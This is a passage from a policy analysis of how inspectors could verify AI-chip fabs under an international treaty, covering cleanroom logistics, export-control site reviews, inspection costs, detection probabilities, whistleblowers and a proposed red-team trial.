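People shed skin, hair and fibres that can ruin a circuit, so everyone who enters a cleanroom wears a hooded suit, gloves and overshoes. Inspectors would have to do the same and use low-dust notebooks instead of ordinary paper. If dressing takes 20 minutes and each pair of inspectors takes a break every four hours, a 17-hour count of the machines would take over an hour and a half longer. That is inconvenient but manageable, since hundreds of employees follow the same rules on every shift.

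Wafers spend most of their time in sealed pods or inside machines, so an inspector who walks down an aisle and reads nameplates poses little danger to them. Opening a pod is riskier. Staff should do it at a station built for the purpose, while the inspector reads the wafer's number through a window or on a camera.

Instruments need more preparation. Photoresist reacts to blue and ultraviolet light, so the lithography area has yellow lighting and its managers would probably forbid a camera flash. An infrared laser scanner should not affect the resist, but its fan and tripod have to be clean. In many cleanrooms, the floor is made of perforated metal panels that would reflect radar pulses, so inspectors would have to lift a panel or work on bare concrete in the subfab.

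Cleaning and approving a scanner could easily take longer than the two hours' notice that suits an unannounced visit. The inspectorate could avoid the delay by keeping approved instruments in a sealed cabinet at each fab. The operator would then have months to tamper with them, so inspectors should check the seal and then measure a reference object they have brought with them. States have long taken an interest in inspectors' equipment too, and the precautions Baker lists include checking nuclear inspectors' instruments when they reach the host country.

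Some gases in a fab are dangerous. Silane, which deposition tools use as a source of silicon, can catch fire on contact with air, and arsine is poisonous in very small amounts. Inspectors in the subfab would need safety training and an escort to tell them which valves not to touch. A gas alarm would empty the building, and an operator could trigger one to end an awkward search. The agreement should let inspectors watch the exits during an evacuation and extend their visit by the time lost.

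Vibration matters mostly near the scanners and the most precise measuring tools. Walking past them is harmless, but drilling through a wall to insert a camera could blur the pattern on a wafer and spread dust. Before drilling, inspectors can seal off the area and wait for the nearest scanner to stop for maintenance, as long as someone guards the wall until then.

### Outsiders who already enter fabs

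Equipment makers' engineers routinely work in fabs, assembling new machines and servicing old ones. Large customers, including carmakers, send auditors to check a fab's quality controls. So fabs already have changing rooms, escorts and secrecy agreements for visitors, which inspectors could use too.

Repair engineers and customers are easier for a fab's operator to accept than inspectors would be. The operator needs the engineers to fix its machines and wants the customers' orders. It knows when these visitors are coming, and it can sue their employers if they leak something. An engineer also normally goes to one machine, while an inspector would want to see all of them and the rooms in between.

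US export controls come closer to a treaty inspection. Under the validated end-user programme, which began in 2007, approved companies in China could receive certain controlled American goods, including chip-making machines, without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires applicants to sign a statement that the company "agrees to allow on-site reviews by U.S. Government officials". The clause does not specify a notice period, a route through the site or what the officials may see. In January 2025 the government added a similar condition for companies seeking approval elsewhere in the chip supply chain, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile (2025).

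The scheme's early record shows that a right of entry is of little use without the host government's agreement. SMIC was one of three companies approved to receive chip-making equipment or materials. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the scheme in its second year. Its report, *Export Controls* (2008), found that American officials had requested only one on-site review, which the two governments then agreed to postpone. China had announced in October 2007 that companies needed its permission to host foreign officials for export-control investigations.

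The officials also had no final procedures. The American export control officer in Beijing told GAO that it was unclear how anyone would conduct a review. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until both problems were solved. The Commerce Department disagreed and said that a classified agreement from 2004 already gave it a way to carry out reviews.

American officials also visited Chinese fabs to check goods sent under ordinary licences. Between 2002 and 2007, the department approved 1,466 licences for chip-making equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 of them required a visit after delivery. The department did not let GAO publish the number of visits that took place, but GAO said that checks on this equipment "remain limited". These findings cover the programme's first years, and practice at the plants that joined later may have been better.

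BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China from the validated end-user programme, effective 31 December 2025, along with a plant in Dalian listed under Intel's name. BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. It said in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it would let the companies keep their existing fabs running but would not license extra capacity or better technology.

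The day before the change, news broke that both companies had received licences for all of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*, citing sources who spoke to Reuters, describes them as annual approvals meant for operation and maintenance, and mentions no on-site checks. According to CustomsMobile, the programme's clause on reviews was still in the regulations in June 2026, but it applies only to companies in the programme, which the Korean plants had left.

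The fabs accepted the American terms because they wanted American machines. A treaty could likewise make a fab's supply of new machines, spare parts and servicing depend on whether it lets inspectors in. This would be a strong incentive for most advanced fabs, but it will weaken in China as Chinese companies make more of these machines.

### Who would inspect

A fab will be more willing to admit inspectors it does not regard as competitors or spies. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. It distinguishes three arrangements: states inspect each other, the treaty creates a new organisation, or an existing organisation takes on the work.

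In treaties between two countries, 95 percent of the mechanisms used the countries' own inspectors. In treaties with more members, 47 percent used inspectors from an international organisation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They argue that a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

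The figures show which arrangements governments have agreed to in the past, not which catch more violations. The analysis is also preliminary, since it came out of a two-day research event. But the trade-secret problem supports the same conclusion. American officials in a Chinese fab would work for the government that is trying to limit China's chip industry, and TSMC would have similar objections to Chinese officials.

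ABACC offers another model. Its inspectors are employees of the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear industries who leave their normal jobs for each mission, and each inspects plants in the other country. In *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, a presentation on ABACC's behalf, Peixoto (2010) says this arrangement gives the agency the best expertise in each country and can greatly reduce costs.

At a fab, this arrangement would be very effective for detection but would seriously compromise trade secrets. A Samsung engineer would quickly notice an odd chamber on a TSMC etcher, but would also understand what TSMC was doing with it. Retired employees of machine makers would be a better choice, because they know the equipment and have already seen many companies' fabs under secrecy agreements.

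Recruiting inspectors may be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 or more for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Fab inspectors would be equipment specialists, so the gap between inspectorate and industry pay should be smaller. A seven-year limit on service, like the OPCW's, would cause more trouble here, because people who know several fabs' secrets would regularly return to the job market. An inspectorate could offer longer careers and pay departing staff to wait a few years before joining a chipmaker.

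Private auditors could also inspect fabs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that either BIS or accredited auditors could check AI chips in data centres. It warns that companies can fake such inspections, and cites the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. The inspectorate should choose and pay any private auditors of fabs, because an auditor who depends on the fab for the next contract has a reason to inspect less thoroughly.

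### What the inspections would cost

The available cost estimates come from Baker and concern AI chips in data centres. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, so Baker thinks inspecting them could take a similar number of visits.

He also estimates the loss from interrupted work. Nuclear energy accounts for about 0.4 percent of the world economy. If each plant loses two days a year to inspections, the world loses about 0.002 percent of its output. For AI chips, he takes a violation of 10,000 chips, which means examining 0.023 percent of all chips each year for a 90 percent chance of detection. He then assumes that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day:

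*0.023% × 100 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.006%*

This would be the loss if AI chips produced all of the world's output, so the real figure would be much lower. Baker calls these extremely rough approximations. He also assumes inspectors can check a fab's production without interrupting it, and warns that otherwise "costs could be much higher".

A separate estimate for fabs can start from the tasks involved. At the slower pace of ten minutes per position, ten inspectors can count all the machines in about four working days. The other numbers below are guesses.

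| Yearly work at one fab | Inspectors | Days | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full count of the machines | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| One check of the layout | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Eight unannounced visits | 4 | 2 each | 64 |
| Total | | | 134 |

ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 543 inspector-days spent on 173 inspections and design checks at 75 facilities, or about seven inspector-days per facility. A fab would therefore need nearly 20 times as much work as the average ABACC site. That seems reasonable, because half of those sites are laboratories, stores and other small facilities, and yearly stocktaking alone can take 70 to 140 inspector-days at a large nuclear plant.

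Twenty fabs would need 2,680 inspector-days a year, or 27 inspectors if each spends 100 days a year in the field. The first year would take more, because inspectors would also have to check the layout of every existing fab from scratch. If that takes eight people 20 days per fab, the total rises to 5,880 inspector-days, or about 59 inspectors. Memory and packaging plants would add to this, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts only three makers of high-bandwidth memory and a handful of packaging plants, so the inspectorate would still be small compared with the IAEA.

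If each inspector costs $300,000 a year, including travel and support, 27 of them cost about $8 million, or $400,000 per fab. A fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month and sells them for an assumed $15,000 each takes in about $20 million a day, so its share of the inspection budget would equal about half an hour of sales. Losing two days of production a year, Baker's assumption for nuclear plants, would cost the fab $40 million in sales, about a hundred times its share of the inspection budget.

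Inspectors can do most of their work while the fab is running, including reading nameplates, scanning walls and following pipes. They would have to stop a machine to read the serial numbers on its internal parts. At 160 wafers an hour and 14 exposures per wafer, stopping an EUV scanner for two hours would lose the fab about 23 finished wafers, worth roughly $340,000, if the scanner is the bottleneck. Inspectors could do most of these internal checks while machines are already down for maintenance. They should still stop one or two running machines of their choice each year, because otherwise the operator could protect an illicit machine by keeping it running during every visit.

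## How likely the inspections are to catch a violation

Nobody has measured how often these inspections would find a hidden machine. Baker writes in a footnote that four measures together appear capable of detecting each attempted violation at least 90 percent of the time: instruments on declared machines, the methods for finding undeclared machines, spot checks for diverted chips, and a waiting period before anyone destroys old chips.

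Each part deals with a different route to secret chips. Only four methods deal with a hidden machine: the undeclared-item inspection, DIV, purchase monitoring, and perimeter and portal monitoring. Together, these four would have to reach a 90 percent chance of detection with almost no help from the other methods.

### Where the 90 percent comes from

Baker does not calculate how likely inspections are to catch a violation. He counts at least five layers of defence against a state that tries to use many chips in secret: two or more against each way of obtaining them, two or more against storing and using them, and human sources. He judges some of the layers highly reliable and adds that similar methods have worked very well in nuclear arms control, but he had no trial in a fab to draw on.

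A 90 percent chance of detection is also the IAEA's standard for catching the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared plants. The agency can aim for a specific probability because it knows how many containers a plant has declared and can choose a large enough sample, whereas inspectors looking for a concealed room have no list to sample from.

The nuclear record is encouraging but limited. According to Baker, the strongest system in each family of nuclear treaties has had no known major failure, but each has faced few or no known attempts at a serious violation. He found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. He names only Iran as having pursued nuclear weapons while applying an Additional Protocol, and Iran denies having pursued them. Even a system that had caught three out of three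 attempts might not be very good, because one that catches 70 percent of attempts would catch three in a row about a third of the time.

Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities without the IAEA noticing, under comprehensive safeguards agreements, a weaker system. Baker also concedes that the public would not know about a weapons programme that stayed secret.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a later working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and three colleagues (2025) give less weight to building checks. They describe six main layers of verification for large-scale AI, and list DIV and inspections for hidden chips among 15 supplementary methods that they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to get around. Their rating does not carry over directly to fabs, because they were writing about data centres, and a rack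 of chips is much easier to hide than a scanner. It is still a good reason not to treat the 2023 figure as settled.

### What repeated visits add

If each visit has the same chance *q* of finding a hidden machine, and one visit's result does not affect the next, the chance of finding it within *k* visits is:

*1 − (1 − q)ᵏ*

At 30 percent a visit, four visits reach 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Seven visits reach 92 percent.

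An undeclared scanner can keep running until inspectors find it. Wafers take about three months to pass through a fab, so the scanner produces no finished dies at first. After that, it produces 125,000 working dies a month, going by the planning figure.

| Visits a year | Average time to detection | Average number of finished dies by then | Chance of a full year undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 months | 875,000 | 24 percent |
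| 8 | 5 months | 310,000 | 6 percent |
| 12 | 3.3 months | 140,000 | 1 percent |

*All rows assume a 30 percent chance per visit, evenly spaced visits, and a scanner that starts work just after one of them.*

Once the first wafers were finished, the scanner would need only about two and a half days to supply 10,000 dies, the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation. To keep a state below that number, inspectors would have to find the machine within roughly three months of its starting work. For a 90 percent chance of finding it, they would need to make seven visits in that time, or one about every 13 days.

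The IAEA uses similar reasoning to schedule its inspections, which are usually one, three or twelve months apart, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Scher and colleagues note that the agency increasingly supplements inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. Cameras at a fab's loading docks and machine hatches would likewise record activity between visits, but inspectors can install them only in places they know about.

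The formula is also too generous for concealed rooms. An inspector who walks past a false wall in March will probably walk past it again in June, for the same reason. Suppose half of all hiding places are so good that these visits never find them, while each visit has a 60 percent chance of finding one of the rest. The first visit still has a 30 percent chance overall, but four visits reach only:

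*0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 0.49*

A hundred visits would not raise the chance of detection above 50 percent. Repeat visits help most when something changes between them, such as which wafers are in the line or which pods the inspectors open. To find a concealed room that never changes, inspectors would do better to try a new method, such as radar, than to repeat a laser scan.

### Measures that fail together

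The chance that at least one of several independent measures succeeds is:

*1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)*

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that measure *i* succeeds, and ∏ means the terms after it are multiplied together. If three measures each have a 70 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 97 percent, which is above Baker's figure.

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the state has found one deception that defeats all three. The total falls to:

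*0.8 × 0.973 ≈ 0.78*

Adding a fourth measure with the same weakness would raise the chance of catching a violation only to 79 percent, and adding more like it could never raise it above 80 percent. A fourth measure that also had a 70 percent chance of success but was unaffected by the deception would raise it to 93 percent. Even if that measure worked only half the time, the chance would rise to 89 percent. An inspectorate with money for one more measure should therefore prefer a mediocre one with different weaknesses to a better one with the same weakness.

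All these percentages are assumptions, but it is possible to say which measures would probably fail together.

| Deception | What it would weaken | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Advance warning of visits | Searches for wafers, chips and small equipment | Checks on scanners, which take weeks to remove; seals and cameras |
| A false floor plan with a believable false wall | The search and the layout check, since inspectors use the plan for both | Old satellite images; builders' records; contractors |
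| False records from a state-owned machine maker | The machine register; purchase records; predictions of power use | Inspectors' own tags and counts |
| A corrupt inspector | Anything that inspector checks alone | Mixed teams; a second team that repeats the work |
| Refusal of entry | Every check inside the fab | Satellites, suppliers' records and intelligence |

The two inspections share too many of these weaknesses to count as independent. Both rely on the state's declaration and on the operator to open doors, and the same team may carry out both on the same visit.

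### Watching the gates

Perimeter and portal monitoring depends less on the floor plan, because the monitors do not need to know what is inside. According to Baker, the United States and the Soviet Union used it at three missile assembly plants in total. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few monitored gates. Sensors on the fence, or cameras with motion detectors, covered the rest of the boundary, and the monitors had their own power supply. The rules banned open underground passages out of the site and required advance notice of helicopter and crane use, except in an emergency.

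The rule on underground passages would be the most important one to include in a fab agreement, since a service tunnel to the building next door would defeat the system. Monitors at a fab would also spend more of their time on arrivals. Intel's first EUV scanner in Ireland came on more than 35 trucks, and monitors could follow each crate in such a delivery until the machine appeared in the register.

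Baker would also have inspectors look for construction materials. Digging a bay of 80 square metres to a depth of ten metres would remove 800 cubic metres of ground. Once loose, that would be about 1,000 cubic metres, enough to fill a hundred ten-cubic-metre trucks. An operator could hide those trucks among the traffic of a declared building project, but would struggle to explain them at a finished plant.

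Monitors at the gates would not stop bare dies carried in a backpack, and they would miss any machine that arrived before they did. Gate monitoring is also expensive. Keeping two people at one gate day and night takes about ten staff. At $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, several times the fab's share of the inspection budget. New START left out this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it had been expensive and not very useful. It would be easiest to justify at a fab under construction, when most machines arrive, or for a few months after an unexplained delivery.

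### Following the machines from their makers

Purchase records can show that a machine is missing from the declarations even if nobody knows where it is:

*unexplained machines = machines made − machines destroyed − machines declared anywhere*

Inspectors could feasibly compare the number of EUV scanners shipped with the number they can account for, because one company makes them all and had shipped only 190 by March 2023. If one is missing, inspectors can start at its last known address. The comparison would reveal a missing scanner even behind a well-built false wall, as long as the maker's records were accurate.

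Etchers and deposition tools are much harder to tally because they come from many makers and often change hands. Inspectors might not learn that a dealer had sold one for parts.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) names EUV machines and silicon wafers as examples of equipment and materials that governments could control. Controls on materials would add another check, because a hidden scanner needs wafers, photoresist and spare parts for as long as it runs, and the state would have to cheat on its purchases repeatedly. According to Baker, intelligence agencies monitored nuclear-related trade through informants and intercepted shipments. The 2015 nuclear agreement went further by requiring Iran to report a wide range of purchases.

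Hiding something can also require suppliers who will then know about it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that wants to hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water, and so needs one of the few companies that know how to do that. A concealed scanner bay needs a crane, a very steady pedestal and hundreds of connections, and probably few contractors have installed all three.

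### Staff who know

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal a hidden machine even if inspectors don't find where it is kept. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the machine and how loyal they are.

The more people know about the machine, the more likely one of them is to tell inspectors. As a rough calculation, if 100 people know and each has a one percent chance of telling inspectors in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If only 20 know, it is 18 percent. Intel's first EUV scanner took more than 100 ASML staff to assemble, while an extra etcher might need only a handful of people. A state can also lower the one percent for everyone at once by choosing the most loyal staff and watching them closely.

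In a country that watches its citizens, a compromised computer or a camera pointing at the screen could expose a whistleblower's encrypted messages to inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate run a secure office near the plant, and that employers regularly send relevant staff there for private talks of equal length, so that an employee who reported something would look like everyone else. TSMC has around 100,000 employees, so the visits would have to concentrate on people likely to know about a violation, such as those who install machines and maintain the subfab.

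At the office, employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and say whether anything was wrong. This helps because a technician may not know that a machine is secret until he sees that it is missing from the list. The inspectorate could also offer money or asylum. The US financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines they help bring about, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Baker and colleagues suggest discouraging false accusations by paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

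The secret EUV project in Shenzhen supports both views. It stayed out of the news for years, but people familiar with it eventually talked to reporters.

National intelligence agencies could also supply stolen documents and intercepted messages. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it investigated in all of them except Iraq after the Gulf War.

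### Violations with no hidden machine

A fab can break an agreement without hiding any machines. If ten declared scanners run 75 percent of the time but the operator reports 60 percent, the unreported output equals that of two and a half more scanners running at the reported rate. Inspectors could find every machine and wall where the plan shows it and report no problem.

To catch this, inspectors need the usage counters and wafer accounts, or Baker's instruments on the machines and their power supplies. They would also need to know what the wafers are for. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests inspecting fabs to confirm that they make only authorised designs, or no more than a set number of chips. Either check would reveal more of the owner's secrets than counting machines does.

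The two inspections also can't detect a fab at another site. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that secret fabs can't make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex to build covertly. That is probably true of a complete modern fab, but the argument is weaker for a smaller plant whose operator uses older DUV machines and accepts low yields, since the Shenzhen project hid a machine that filled nearly a whole factory floor.

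These gaps reduce the value of a high detection rate at declared fabs, because a state can choose whichever way of cheating it thinks safest. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden machine but only a 40 percent chance of noticing false output figures, a careful cheat will falsify the figures. Any additional inspection money should then go to instruments and wafer accounts, even if another search for machines would be easier to arrange.

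### From a discrepancy to a finding

Suppose inspectors in the subfab find vacuum pumps running under a part of the cleanroom that the plan shows as a storeroom. Most such discoveries will have innocent explanations. If two percent of fabs hide a machine, and a check flags 90 percent of those fabs but also ten percent of the others, then a flagged fab has about a 16 percent chance of hiding a machine. If a second independent check with the same accuracy also flagged the fab, the chance would rise to 62 percent, and a third flag would raise it to 94 percent.

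Inspectors would therefore first ask for an explanation, as the IAEA normally does. The operator might say that the pumps serve an etcher two bays away and produce a drawing of the pipes. Baker and colleagues note that arms control studies have found standing consultative commissions useful at this stage, because the two sides already have a place to discuss awkward questions.

If the drawing doesn't match the pipes, the inspectors come back. Baker and colleagues propose a focused investigation, in which inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to the suspicious area. At the fab, they could trace every pipe from the pumps, measure the storeroom's walls on all levels and interview the maintenance crew. The IAEA sometimes has part of a plant shut down while it recounts the nuclear material. The trouble and expense of such follow-ups also give an honest operator a reason to keep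 its records in order.

The operator may instead refuse to open the storeroom, or agree and then postpone the date. Delay helps a cheat, because three months would probably be enough to take a scanner apart and refit the room, and a scanner kept running would support another 375,000 dies in that time. The agreement should set a deadline of days for opening the storeroom, and let inspectors seal it and watch its exits until then. Stopping the whole fab would be too harsh at this point, since an innocent owner could lose $20 million in sales a day.

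While the inspectors wait, they can compare the pumps with everything else they know about the country. The IAEA calls this state evaluation. According to Krawec's 2026 conference paper, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the agency draws on the state's own reports, on inspections and other field work, and on open sources, databases and information volunteered by other governments. Analysts compare these three streams and reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. Krawec recommends the same cross-checking for AI.

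The state's information would include the floor plan and the machine register. The inspectors' would include wall measurements and observations of which pumps are running. Other sources might include a customs record for an etcher that no fab has declared, or a job advertisement for technicians to service a model the fab says it does not have. None of these would prove much alone, but if they all pointed to the same room, an innocent explanation would be hard to believe.

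Some of this work could start before any treaty. Krawec rates a public database of open-source information on AI as highly feasible, because it needs no government's permission. The IAEA's equivalent collects new material twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting it. Krawec rates detailed hardware inventories low for now, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. Her example is a data centre, but a fab's machine register has the same problem.

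The inquiry could end with the inspectors accepting the explanation, finding an undeclared machine, or reporting that they could not establish whether the fab was complying. The last result has to carry consequences, or a violator's best defence would be to refuse entry. According to Baker, the IAEA can report a state only because it cannot verify that the state is complying, and North Korea's refusal to open the suspected waste sites at Yongbyon reached the Security Council that way. The agency seems to keep such reports for serious cases with fairly clear evidence. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

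An inspectorate can only report what it found. Member governments would then have to decide what to do, as they do after an IAEA report. One response is to halt production, as the draft treaty requires wherever monitoring is infeasible. Outsiders could roughly check a halt without the operator's help, because satellite images and electricity use can show whether a fab has shut down.

### A trial in a working fab

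The most direct way to replace these assumed percentages with measured ones is to hide things in a real fab and send inspectors to find them. Baker and colleagues recommend piloting new verification technology, then having expert teams try to defeat it (red teaming). They do not describe a trial in a fab, but the same order would suit one.

To test the inspectors without building a secret room, the fab could leave real machines out of the register it gives them and redraw the plan so that a real service room appears as solid wall. Some visits should use an accurate declaration, and the inspectors should not know which. A team that has seen the true layout would recognise the changes, so each visit needs new inspectors or a different fab.

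In a second round, a red team of former fab engineers could swap nameplates, move wafers during the search and put up a temporary wall in front of an idle etcher. Their pay should depend on how much they keep hidden.

The trial would need many hidden items to test Baker's figure. If inspectors found all of ten, they could only be 95 percent confident that their true rate was above 74 percent. To show a rate above 90 percent with the same confidence, they would have to find 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46. Hiding five items on each of six visits would provide 30, which would be enough if finding one did not make the others easier to find. The trial would also include six visits with accurate declarations. At 70 inspector-days for each full count and layout check, the 12 visits would take 840 inspector-days. At $3,000 a day, that is about $2.5 million, plus whatever the fab charges for its time.

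False alarms need the same attention. Inspectors should record every legitimate machine or wall they question, how long the operator takes to explain it, and whether they accept the explanation. A method that finds every hidden etcher but raises 200 doubtful cases on each visit would wear out both sides.

A trial would probably overstate how well inspections would work against a real state. The fab's staff would not be afraid to speak, the machine makers would have no reason to lie, and nobody would spend billions of dollars on the deception. The trial also could not show how a government would behave when inspectors ask to open a wall. But organisers could record which methods found each item and which missed it. If the search, the wall measurements and the utility readings all missed the same rooms, the inspectorate would know that these methods fail together, and roughly how often.
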